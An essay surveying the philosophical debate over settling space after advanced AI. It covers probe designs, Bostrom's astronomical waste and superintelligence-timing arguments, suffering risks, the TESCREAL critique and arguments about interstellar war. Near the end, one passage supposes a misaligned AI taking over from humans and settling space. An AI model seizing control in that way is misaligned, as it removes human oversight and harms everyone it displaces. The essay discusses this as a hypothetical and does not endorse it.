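# Whether to Settle Space After Advanced AI

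## How AI could settle space, and the argument that an empty universe is a loss

Cosmic expansion means humans, digital people or machines settling space or using its resources, as far away as other stars and galaxies. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be good. Some think that if the universe is left empty, vast numbers of good lives will never exist. Others expect expansion to multiply suffering, start wars that no authority could stop, or give permanent power to whoever expands first.

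Whether to settle space has long had little practical importance, because no one could do it. Advanced AI may change that. Some researchers expect superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It might follow an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability once AI does most of the research that improves AI. If that happens this century, the engineering labor needed for interstellar travel could become cheap, and people now alive could have to decide whether to settle space.

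### Machines instead of crews

Expansion after AI would probably rely on machines rather than crews in ships. A crew needs air, food, medicine, shielding and a working society for the whole trip. Ivliev (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that machines can be small and lie dormant for ages, and that if their builders launch enough of them, the expansion can succeed even if many fail. In his example, a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometer of space at Earth's distance from the Sun in nine hours. The probe would cross 100 light-years in about 10,000 years and the whole Galaxy in about 10 million.

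A self-replicating probe is an automated spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on. A Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output, could power the launches. Any inhabitants might be digital people, which are conscious minds that run on computers and matter morally as humans do, if such minds are possible.

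None of this exists, and the closest current work is computing in orbit. SpaceX unveiled a data-center satellite in June 2026, ahead of an application to fly up to a million of them. Ivliev treats such plans as commercial ambitions rather than engineering results.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out a design for reaching other galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. If humans could travel between galaxies fairly easily, aliens could too. They assume that humans will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task a person can do. They allow "the next few millennia" for AI and self-replicating machines to arrive.

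"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a payload of 30 grams, consisting of a self-replicating machine and its AI. The figure is based on the acorn, which weighs one gram and contains what it needs to build a large structure that makes more acorns. The paper's upper limit is 500 tons, from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting the power by dismantling Mercury and turning it into solar collectors. One square kilometer of solar panels on the surface powers the first mines. A tenth of the energy is used to launch material into space, where machines turn it into collectors that beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, and that half the planet is usable. Each batch supplies the power to mine a larger one,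 so growth is exponential. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

The probes then leave from fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns, at an assumed efficiency of one half, and carry fuel only for braking. Braking is the expensive part. To stop from speed v, a probe needs a starting mass of

m₀ = m₁ × exp( artanh(v/c) / k )

where m₁ is the mass that arrives, c is the speed of light and k measures the engine's performance. For a fusion engine k is about 0.084, and stopping 30 grams from 80 percent of light speed takes a probe of nearly 14 tonnes. For fission k is about 0.040, and a 31-tonne probe can stop from only 50 percent.

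Each probe flies straight to its target galaxy, since coasting requires only time. The expansion of the universe limits the probes' range, because it carries distant galaxies away faster than a slow probe can follow.

| Braking engine | Launch speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
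| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm's entire output goes to the launchers. In the fusion case, 1.52 billion probes at 9 × 10^20 joules each need about 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a sixth of that reaches the probes after losses, so launching them all takes 21,600 seconds, the six hours of the paper's title. Replicators that arrive would build their own swarms, and within two or three generations they could reach nearly every star.

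Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and engine efficiency the weakest part of the design. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, and the number of spare probes needed rises exponentially with the density of such grains. Their dust estimate implies about 31 probes for each of the farthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives several hundred trillion. Lower engine efficiency would matter less. They assume fission at 90 percent of its theoretical efficiency, while current reactor designs could exceed 50 percent. At 50 percent, the 31-tonne probe grows to about 3,400 tonnes, and the launch takes about two days instead of half an hour.

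So the count of four billion galaxies could easily be wrong. The claim that one star's energy is enough to start is much more reliable, since even the 500-ton replicator needs only thousands of years of sunlight. The design also leaves out dust shields and magnetic sails, either of which would help.

The time needed to invent all this is harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho complain that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might get but have barely considered how difficult a Dyson sphere is to build. They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilization of AI agents to produce technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it plausible that automating AI research would make AI improve very fast, but they think almost no one has studied whether a huge supply of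 expert labor would then yield starships in a couple of years. They propose that researchers pick one technology, fix the number and speed of the AI workers, and estimate how long they would take to develop it.

They know of one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that could double in size within weeks. If a similar doubling time were possible on Mercury, the schedule would be much shorter than 31 years, which is only about six of Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year cycles. No one seems to have checked whether it is possible there.

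### Who would live there

Probes could fill the galaxy without anyone living there, but the writer Holden Karnofsky makes the case that people would live there too in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. Software is easy to copy, so one digital person could become a thousand in an afternoon, and faster computers would let them think and work faster than humans. Karnofsky argues that their economy could double every year or even every month, while today's takes decades. The population would grow with the economy until it needed more energy and metal than the solar system can supply. Digital people could then leave fairly easily, since they could live anywhere that computers run.

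Karnofsky also thinks AI could lead to digital people quickly, and this century. People who doubt that AI will progress that fast can still accept that a galaxy-wide digital civilization is possible. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he suggests that many people would find such a civilization plausible if humanity had 100,000 years to get there.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that digital people would be conscious. Long (2022), in *Digital people*, examines Karnofsky's version of an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. It holds that if surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one at a time with digital equivalents, it is hard to believe that experience would fade out along the way. Long contrasts this with Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that the brain's chemistry does work that silicon cannot simply take over. If Godfrey-Smith is right,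 the expansion could still happen, because software can mine asteroids without being conscious, but it would not contain any conscious digital lives.

### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the classic statement of the argument that an empty universe is a loss. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, points out that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy, which is then gone for good. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people. Bostrom assumes that their lives would be worth living, an assumption discussed in the next section. If extra good lives make the world better, then every year of delay in reaching the stars is a loss.

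To estimate the cost he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and gives it about 10^13 stars. Published designs suggest that a civilization could draw 10^42 computer operations a second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17. So

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

human minds could run at once. Allowing each a life of about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives, or by Bostrom's rounding about 10^29 a second.

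This figure assumes that digital people are possible. Bostrom offers a lower one for readers who doubt this. If an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would mean more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives forgone, fifteen orders of magnitude fewer than in the digital case. He says the exact numbers matter less than how large they are.

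Bostrom concludes that people should be careful rather than hurry, because a small increase in the chance of success can outweigh a long delay in expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the stars stay usable for T years and yield value at a steady rate, and that humanity reaches them with probability p after a delay of d years. The expected value is then proportional to p × (T − d). If T is a billion years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of the total. Adding a single percentage point to p would make up for at least 10 million years of delay, and more if success was initially far from certain.

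Existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, lowers p. Bostrom says utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should make reducing it their first four priorities. By his reasoning, delaying superintelligence by a year to make it safer is worthwhile if this cuts existential risk by even one part in a billion, provided the delay adds no dangers of its own.

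### Do the possible people count?

The sum matters only if value adds up across people. Bostrom's argument requires that one person's happiness not count for less because many others are happy too. He thinks this condition can be relaxed. Diversity might be part of what makes a world good, for example, and each additional trillion people might add less of it, but his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of the good keeps adding up. It fails if a flourishing civilization around one star already achieves nearly all the value possible, because 10^38 further lives would then add almost nothing. On that view, staying home would not be a disaster, though extinction still would be.

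His argument also requires that a life not count for less because it comes later, though he says his conclusion would survive some discounting of the future. That seems true only if the discount rate is minuscule or falls toward zero. A constant rate of 1 percent a year divides the value of a benefit 10,000 years away by about 10^43, so 10^38 lives at that distance would count for less than one life today. Utilitarians, at least, commonly reject such discounting of moral goods.

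The deeper objection is that nobody misses out by never existing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. Creating happy people is then not in itself a gain, so it is no loss to anyone if 10^38 possible lives are never lived.

Bostrom's 2003 paper considers how this view would change his advice. If no one now alive will live long enough to use the resources of space, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each living person. That loss is broadly comparable to the harm from world poverty or disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several. But he thinks it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below 1 percent. People who did live that long might gain enormously from cosmic resources, if more resources kept making a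 life better. They would have to survive until those resources became available, so on this view speed matters as well as safety.

Bostrom returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks how fast to build superintelligence if only people now alive count. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The break-even risk is 97 percent, though Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that high.

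His next model adds the option of waiting, which is usually available. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait by his formula is zero for a starting risk of 5 percent, about eight months for 20 percent, and a little over nine years for 50 percent. Discounting later years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens the waits, and assuming a much better life after launch shortens them. In later models, safety work can go fastest once researchers have the finished system. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it. In his 2003 paper, by contrast, one percentage point of safety was worth a delay of 10 million years.

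A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the calculation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it in favor of acceleration anyway. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not call the person-affecting stance correct but thought it might form part of a more plausible view. In his introduction to the paper on the forum, Bostrom wrote that he had left the perspective of minimizing existential risk to future work that "might never get done."

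Nothing in the 2026 calculation favors settling space, because its gains come from medicine and people could enjoy them on Earth. Someone with 1,400 years to live could not even cross the Galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years wide. On a person-affecting view, living people have a reason to want superintelligence soon, but they have a reason to want other galaxies only if they might live vastly longer than 1,400 years.

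The strict person-affecting view has an awkward consequence of its own, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote. Almost any large policy changes who has children with whom, and when, and so changes which people come to exist. The view therefore gives no reason to spare people three centuries from now a ruined climate, because those particular people would not have existed under a different policy. Many will find that hard to accept, but they can reject it without accepting the astronomical waste argument. They can hold that whoever comes to exist should have a good life, yet deny that there is any reason to make more people, in which case an empty galaxy is still no loss.

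### The TESCREAL critique

Other critics object to the origins and present effects of such visions more than to their premises. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of movements with followers in Silicon Valley. Extropianism and cosmism include the hope of settling space. Longtermism holds that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

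In their paper on the bundle, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices persist among those building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the systems' makers avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems for safety.

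Even if the ancestry claim is true, it does not show that any of Bostrom's premises is false. It does give a reason to examine the premise that requires someone to decide which future lives are worth creating, because eugenicists made that kind of judgment very badly. The claim about the present does not depend on this history, and it would matter even if every number in *Astronomical Waste* were right.

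Torres also charges that longtermists count the nonbirth of trillions as worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and so have a license to neglect or harm living people. Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the bundle is not a single creed, since plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to settle space. Brennan also argues that concern for people not yet born is ordinary, and that most people rely on it when they think about climate change. Large funders in effective altruism split their money between present and future people, and what helps now, such as peace and health, usually helps later too. In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Avital Balwit similarly argued that Torres's earlier essays misdescribe longtermism and miss its variety. Torres answered in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit had got almost everything wrong and was defending her boss, because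 she worked at the institute that Bostrom ran. Armstrong and Sandberg also wrote their paper there.

Brennan's evidence about how longtermists behave is fairly persuasive. It is less helpful on what the argument permits, since Bostrom did tell utilitarians to put existential risk ahead of everything else. Brennan also holds that the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry, whatever their philosophy. This reasoning works for extinction, which would kill people who are alive today. It does not extend to settling space, because no living person is worse off if a distant galaxy stays empty. The case for going depends almost entirely on whether people who might never exist count morally.

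## Whether a settled universe would hold more happiness or more suffering

If possible people count morally, the ones who would live in misery count too. Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost if the universe stays empty assumes they would be worth living. Some might not be, and if even one in a million of his 10^38 lives were miserable, that would be 10^32 miserable lives.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth. Extinction would leave an empty universe, which has zero value because nobody in it is happy or suffers. A settled universe could be worth far more than zero or far less. Preventing extinction therefore does not prevent s-risks, and could make them more likely, since an extinct civilization cannot cause suffering.

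### Tomasik's case against expansion

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), the essayist Brian Tomasik argues that settling space would probably increase suffering. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured the rest could run vastly more computation than biology does now, and some of that computation might be able to suffer. Total suffering would rise unless that share was extremely small.

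Simulations could add to the suffering in a settled universe. A superintelligence that wanted to know what kinds of aliens exist might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, creating huge numbers of animals, most of which would die painfully soon after birth. Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines," useful programs whose inner workings resemble animal pain closely enough that they really suffer. An AI economy might run them in enormous numbers without anyone intending cruelty. Settlers could also spread wild animals by terraforming planets, or making them habitable for life from Earth. Tomasik thinks digital minds may make this last worry moot, because terraforming would take thousands of years and digital minds do not need habitable planets.

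Expansion might also relieve some suffering. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions," in which probes would help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik points out that nobody has found any, that most alien life may be microbes or plants, and that environmentalists would want people to leave it alone. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents.

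That estimate covers only suffering, so someone could put the chance at 99 percent and still expect a wonderful future. Tomasik doesn't expect one, because he doubts that happiness can make up for extreme suffering. In *Omelas and Space Colonization* he compares expansion to Ursula K. Le Guin's story of a joyful city that depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. He expects a settled universe to have a much worse ratio of suffering to happiness than that city. By 2022 he had come to feel that happiness has a tiny amount of value in itself, though not enough to outweigh extreme suffering.

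Much of this, like Bostrom's larger estimate, depends on whether software can be conscious. If it cannot, neither Tomasik's programs nor Bostrom's digital people could suffer or be happy, but biological settlers and any wild animals they took with them still could.

Tomasik nevertheless advises people who share his fears not to try to block expansion. He thinks someone will keep developing the technology unless extreme measures are used to stop it, and that the developers will end up with most of the world's power. He would rather offer supporters of expansion a deal in which they could settle space but would take steps against suffering, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that contain suffering. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by betraying the other once but both do better by cooperating over time. In Robert Axelrod's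 tournaments of this game, the best strategies never betrayed first. Tomasik also fears that a hostile campaign would turn the public against the idea of reducing suffering.

This seems like good advice even for people who think he is wrong about the total, since they also have reason to want fewer suffering simulations. As a near-term example of a deal, Tomasik suggests that the two camps cancel opposing donations and fund a project they both like. Both sides can give up the money at the same time, but a promise about how to treat digital minds in another galaxy is much harder to enforce.

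### MacAskill's case for optimism

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill concludes that the future will probably be good on balance. The argument he calls key, quoted in Persson and Savulescu's *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), is that "people sometimes produce good things just because the things are good" but rarely produce bad things because they are bad. Even atrocities are usually a means to something else, such as power, or a side effect of pursuing it.

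In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization he cofounded, MacAskill said he thinks many possible futures would waste nearly all of humanity's potential and end up a little better or a little worse than nothing. In a few, people who care about morality would try to create the best world they could, while hardly anyone would try to create the worst. The expected value of the future could then be well above zero even if the typical future is mediocre.

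Altruists could increase happiness without being in charge. If a selfish group wanted workers to build monuments for it, altruists could offer the group something in return for making the workers happy. In a very rich civilization, making them happy would use almost none of the selfish group's resources.

MacAskill accepts that the worst possible world is more bad than the best is good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best ones. But he thinks it matters more that very good futures are more likely than very bad ones.

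Persson and Savulescu accept his claim about motives but not the conclusion he draws from it. They argue that causing harm is much easier than doing good, so people will cause a lot of harm by mistake or while pursuing something else. Anyone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many. They add that even if the best future is more likely than the worst, a moderately bad one could be more likely than either.

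The point about moderately bad futures is a serious problem for MacAskill. The car example is a weaker objection because it is about destruction. A civilization that breaks down may leave the universe empty, but a civilization would have to keep functioning for a very long time to fill a galaxy with suffering.

### What factory farming suggests

Factory farming is very effective at producing cheap food, and the animals' suffering is a by-product. It did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year (MacAskill, 2025). MacAskill's *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse for the research organization Forethought, suggests that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries.

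So even if MacAskill is right about motives, the result could still be terrible. His hope that wealth will make it easier to be kind also looks weaker. As he notes, the world has become much richer, yet people eat far more meat than they used to and farms treat animals worse.

Technology might still end factory farming, for example by making animal-free meat cheaper than meat from animals. But this would work only because the suffering was no longer profitable, so it would not help digital workers whose suffering was still useful to their owners. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises the worry that our treatment of animals is a bad sign for any AI minds we come to see mainly as tools. *Better Futures* points out that many mistreated groups won better treatment by protesting and organizing. Chickens cannot do that, and engineers could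 design digital minds that never complain.

Trade between groups with different values could lead to suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she deliberately causes suffering because Bob thinks it is bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into this problem closely, although even a small amount of such suffering could ruin an otherwise good future.

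### How much suffering would be too much?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) conclude in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that preventing human extinction is good in expectation. They expect our descendants to want roughly what we would want after careful thought, and to have the technology to get it. They argue that even people who care mainly about suffering have reasons to agree, because humans might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, and because worse settlers might take their place if they died out.

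In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how best to help others, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues said that the expected value could be negative. Other critics there questioned the numbers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate for rescue missions assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic goals as on opposite ones. One reply put the ratio at 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result. Neither figure is based on much evidence.

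The same critics imagine a one-in-a-million chance that settlers fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals. In expectation, that chance adds as much wild-animal suffering as humans could remove by ending all of it on Earth. The critics also suspect that good worlds are harder to make than bad ones, because a very good world may need freedom, friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure, while intense pain is enough to make a world terrible.

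The other disagreement is about whether happiness can cancel out suffering. MacAskill mostly thinks it can. Plant (2023), reviewing MacAskill's book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, describes his position as practically identical to the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being. Plant also objects that the book treats disputed premises as uncontroversial. The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any paradise, however large, a world where even more people do nothing but suffer can be better, as long as it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

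Some critics conclude that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. This is also hard to accept, because it seems to imply that removing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of one life of torture matters more than creating a trillion blissful lives.

A made-up example separates the factual question from the moral one. Suppose that 99 percent of all experience in a settled universe is happy and 1 percent is suffering of equal intensity. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the total is proportional to

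0.99 − 0.01 × w

which is zero when w is 99. If suffering counts more than that, the universe is worse than an empty one. Other shares of suffering give other thresholds:

| Share of experience that is suffering | Total turns negative if suffering counts more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times as much |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 20% | 4 times |

MacAskill estimates in *Better Futures* that bad things such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. The total then turns negative once suffering exceeds about 9 percent of experience at a weight of 10, or 20 percent at a weight of 4. Someone who shares Tomasik's view might reject a universe with 0.1 percent suffering. That person and MacAskill could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether it was worth having. Learning how future people will treat digital minds would help us estimate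 the share of suffering, but not decide how much suffering should count.

They disagree less about what to do. The forum critics quoted here do not want anyone to make extinction more likely, and they would prefer more work on the quality of any future lives.

### Surviving without flourishing

*Better Futures* makes a similar recommendation from a more optimistic starting point. MacAskill separates "Surviving," the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing," how good the future is on average if we avoid that loss. He places s-risks under Flourishing, although the series is mostly about making good futures better.

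He supposes that we have an 80 percent chance of surviving and that, if we survive, the future achieves 10 percent of the value of the best feasible one. Both numbers are close to his own views. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 20 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 80 percent × 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

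MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that one mistake could lose most of the value of a future that people would probably find wonderful, which would explain a figure as low as 10 percent. A rich and free society might treat its digital workers as property, or fill the galaxy with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge mattered too. They illustrate this with a model that multiplies several factors together to get the value of the future. With five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average future is worth (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent of the maximum.

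Staying small could also be a mistake. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. This uses their figure of 20 billion galaxies that we could affect, which is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's count.

If one happy solar system is instead close to as good as a future can get, suffering may matter even more. Suppose the value of happiness and the disvalue of suffering are counted separately, each with its own limit, and one solar system's worth of either goes more than halfway to its limit. A civilization spread over 10^22 stars would then lose more than half its possible value if it devoted just one star's worth of resources to suffering.

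The multiplication model cannot show whether the future will be better than nothing, because its factors never go below zero. Its result also depends heavily on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical response, points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could have only about 10^-20 of the best one's value. Improving the future would then be astronomically more important than surviving, a much stronger conclusion than MacAskill's. His own estimate, however, has risen from below 1 percent in *What We Owe the Future* to between 5 and 10 percent.

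He says the best objection to his view is that improving the far future may be much harder than preventing a disaster. He suspects that making good futures better is a higher priority than reducing s-risks, partly because s-risks are so hard to reduce, but he is far from certain.

### If the settlers are AIs or aliens

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, could take over from humans and settle space itself. The standard example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Tomasik thinks even this AI would do science, perhaps including experiments on conscious creatures, and would run mines and factories with machines that might be conscious. Humans, however, might be more likely to simulate minds like their own, which could suffer in ways we would recognize. Tomasik thinks some misaligned AIs would cause more suffering than a humane AI and others less.

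MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it matters whether an AI that took over would make happy paperclips or unhappy ones. Even if the AI killed everyone, a civilization of some kind would continue. Anyone who fears an AI takeover because of its effect on the far future therefore has to believe that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilization is better than none.

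MacAskill's argument from motives relies on evidence about human behavior, so it offers little reassurance about an AI with no interest in anyone's welfare. Such an AI would have no reason to create happiness for its own sake. If it caused suffering as a by-product, there might be no altruists left with anything to offer it in exchange for stopping.

If humans did not settle space, aliens might settle it instead. Tomasik illustrates the tradeoff by valuing expansion under human values at −0.5 and expansion by aliens at −1. With these numbers, humans should settle space if the chance that aliens would otherwise do so is above 50 percent. But an expansion that starts on Earth might not keep its humane values. If there is an even chance that it turns out as badly as the alien one, its expected value falls to −0.75, and the chance of aliens has to be above 75 percent. Tomasik finds it hard to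 be that confident that aliens would come.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* puts the chance that aliens eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. He also thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would rebuild civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If both chances are 50 percent and independent, and the new civilization also settles space, there is a 75 percent chance that someone replaces us. That is Tomasik's break-even point, so on these rough numbers even someone who expects expansion to be harmful could favor or oppose settling space. Later settlers would reach fewer galaxies, because the universe would have expanded further before they set out, and this is one reason for such a person to oppose it.

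People who expect expansion to be good have less reason to prevent human extinction if others might settle space in our place. MacAskill suggests that if these replacements would do as well as we would, preventing human extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it first appears.

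## Whether settling space would make civilization safer or lead to war

Some people want to settle space as insurance, whatever they think of the lives that might one day fill it. If civilization exists only on Earth, one disaster could end it. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX made this argument when it offered shares to the public in 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's filing, in which SpaceX warned of the danger of living on a single planet and wrote that it does not want humans to end up like the dinosaurs. Fortune also described the goal of a permanent Mars colony with at least a million people.

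Jeff Bezos, founder of the rocket company Blue Origin, has a different version of the safety argument, in which moving heavy industry into space protects Earth itself. Milligan (2024) similarly suggests in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* that the technology for bringing metals back from asteroids could also carry away nuclear waste and captured carbon dioxide. These measures might make Earth a better place to live, but they would not give anyone a refuge if Earth were lost.

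### Which dangers a colony escapes

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, breaks the insurance argument into steps. A catastrophe can end civilization only if it hits every settlement. That is much less likely if a disaster in one settlement does not cause disasters in the others. A disaster in one space colony would not cause disasters in the others.

That last step is true of only some dangers. Suppose Earth has a 10 percent chance of destruction over some period, half from disasters that would stay on Earth and half from disasters that would also reach every colony. A Mars colony with similar odds would cut the chance of losing everyone from 10 percent to a little over 5 percent, but a thousand more colonies could not cut it below 5 percent.

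Musk told the magazine *Tablet* that natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI threaten humanity, according to Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026). A self-sufficient Mars colony would survive an asteroid that hit Earth, and it would survive a world war if nobody attacked it. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Gottlieb cites, thinks a hostile AI that struck Earth would probably strike every colony too.

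Al Globus, a supporter of space settlement, is more hopeful. In *Not so dark skies* (The Space Review, 2020), he suggests that even a superintelligence might struggle to cross the vacuum between settlements. This seems unlikely, because radio signals take at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a colony there would need computers to stay alive.

Colonies give the best protection against some of the smallest risks, such as asteroid impacts. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019) gives the traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a one-in-100-million chance per year of causing human extinction, or one in a million per century. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind over the next century at one in six.

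A colony might also come too late to protect people from advanced AI. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build. Advanced AI might build one much faster, but the AI would already exist by then. SpaceX now develops AI too, because Musk merged his company xAI into it three months before the filing.

Musk has also proposed storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, in case of a new dark age. People who had forgotten how to build rockets could not retrieve it, and InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) points out that he has not explained how future generations would get access to it.

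### Torres's case for delay

The insurance argument also works only if colonies do not become a danger themselves. Émile Torres argued in a 2018 paper, published under the name Phil Torres, that they would. Torres started from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a government end up at war because they compete for resources, fear one another and want a reputation for violence. Hobbes's solution was a "Leviathan," a state strong enough to make everyone keep the peace.

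Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, reduces Torres's argument to two premises: peace in space would require an interstellar Leviathan, and nobody could build one. The conclusion is that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war.

Torres thinks a Leviathan is impossible for three reasons. Settlers would evolve, or redesign themselves, into new species with different emotions and beliefs that would find it hard to trust each other. The distances would be too great for shared institutions. And weapons would become so powerful that deterrence could fail. A colony that could neither understand its neighbors nor survive their first attack would have a reason to attack first. Torres also imagines a colony that decides to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer.

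Torres argues that settlement should wait, and "the longer the delay, the better." Countries on Earth often keep the peace without a world government, which some scholars credit to democracy and others to trade. Torres answers that nothing guarantees that colonies will be democratic or trade with each other.

Ćirković, an astrophysicist, replies to the point about new species that aggression comes from natural selection, which would no longer shape beings who design themselves. Digital minds, for example, would have no genes to pass on. But any being that wants to survive can fear attack, even if it has no genes. Ćirković also relies on a kind of selection when he argues that an AI devoted to building spaceships would defeat one devoted to paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. If he is right about that, expansion could favor the settlers most eager to expand.

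He is more convincing when he says that new kinds of people would appear on Earth too. If their differences lead to war, it should come sooner among neighbors on one planet than among colonies light-years apart. He thinks Torres's reasoning would therefore justify suppressing diversity on Earth by force, which he finds repugnant.

The argument about distance works for the stars but not for the solar system. Gottlieb uses Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months each way and armies no more than six. Mars is within both limits, but the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is far outside them. Ćirković accepts that delays of thousands of years could cause some of the trouble Torres describes. He compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, but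 by Kohler's figures even years would be much too long for a government to hold together.

Torres also imagines weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, which is what more than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass turned into energy. The destruction would take tens of millions of years. But an attacker could kill the people around a star without destroying the star. Each of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes would leave with about as much energy as 215,000 one-megaton bombs, and their design calls for more than a billion probes. A civilization that could settle other galaxies could also bombard planets around other stars.

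Ćirković argues that defenders would have a huge advantage in supplies and information, and that billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources without a fight. This is a good argument against wars of conquest, but an attacker might only want to eliminate a rival. Danaher doubts that distant colonies would see each other as rivals, and asks why he should care what neighbors 200 light-years away are doing.

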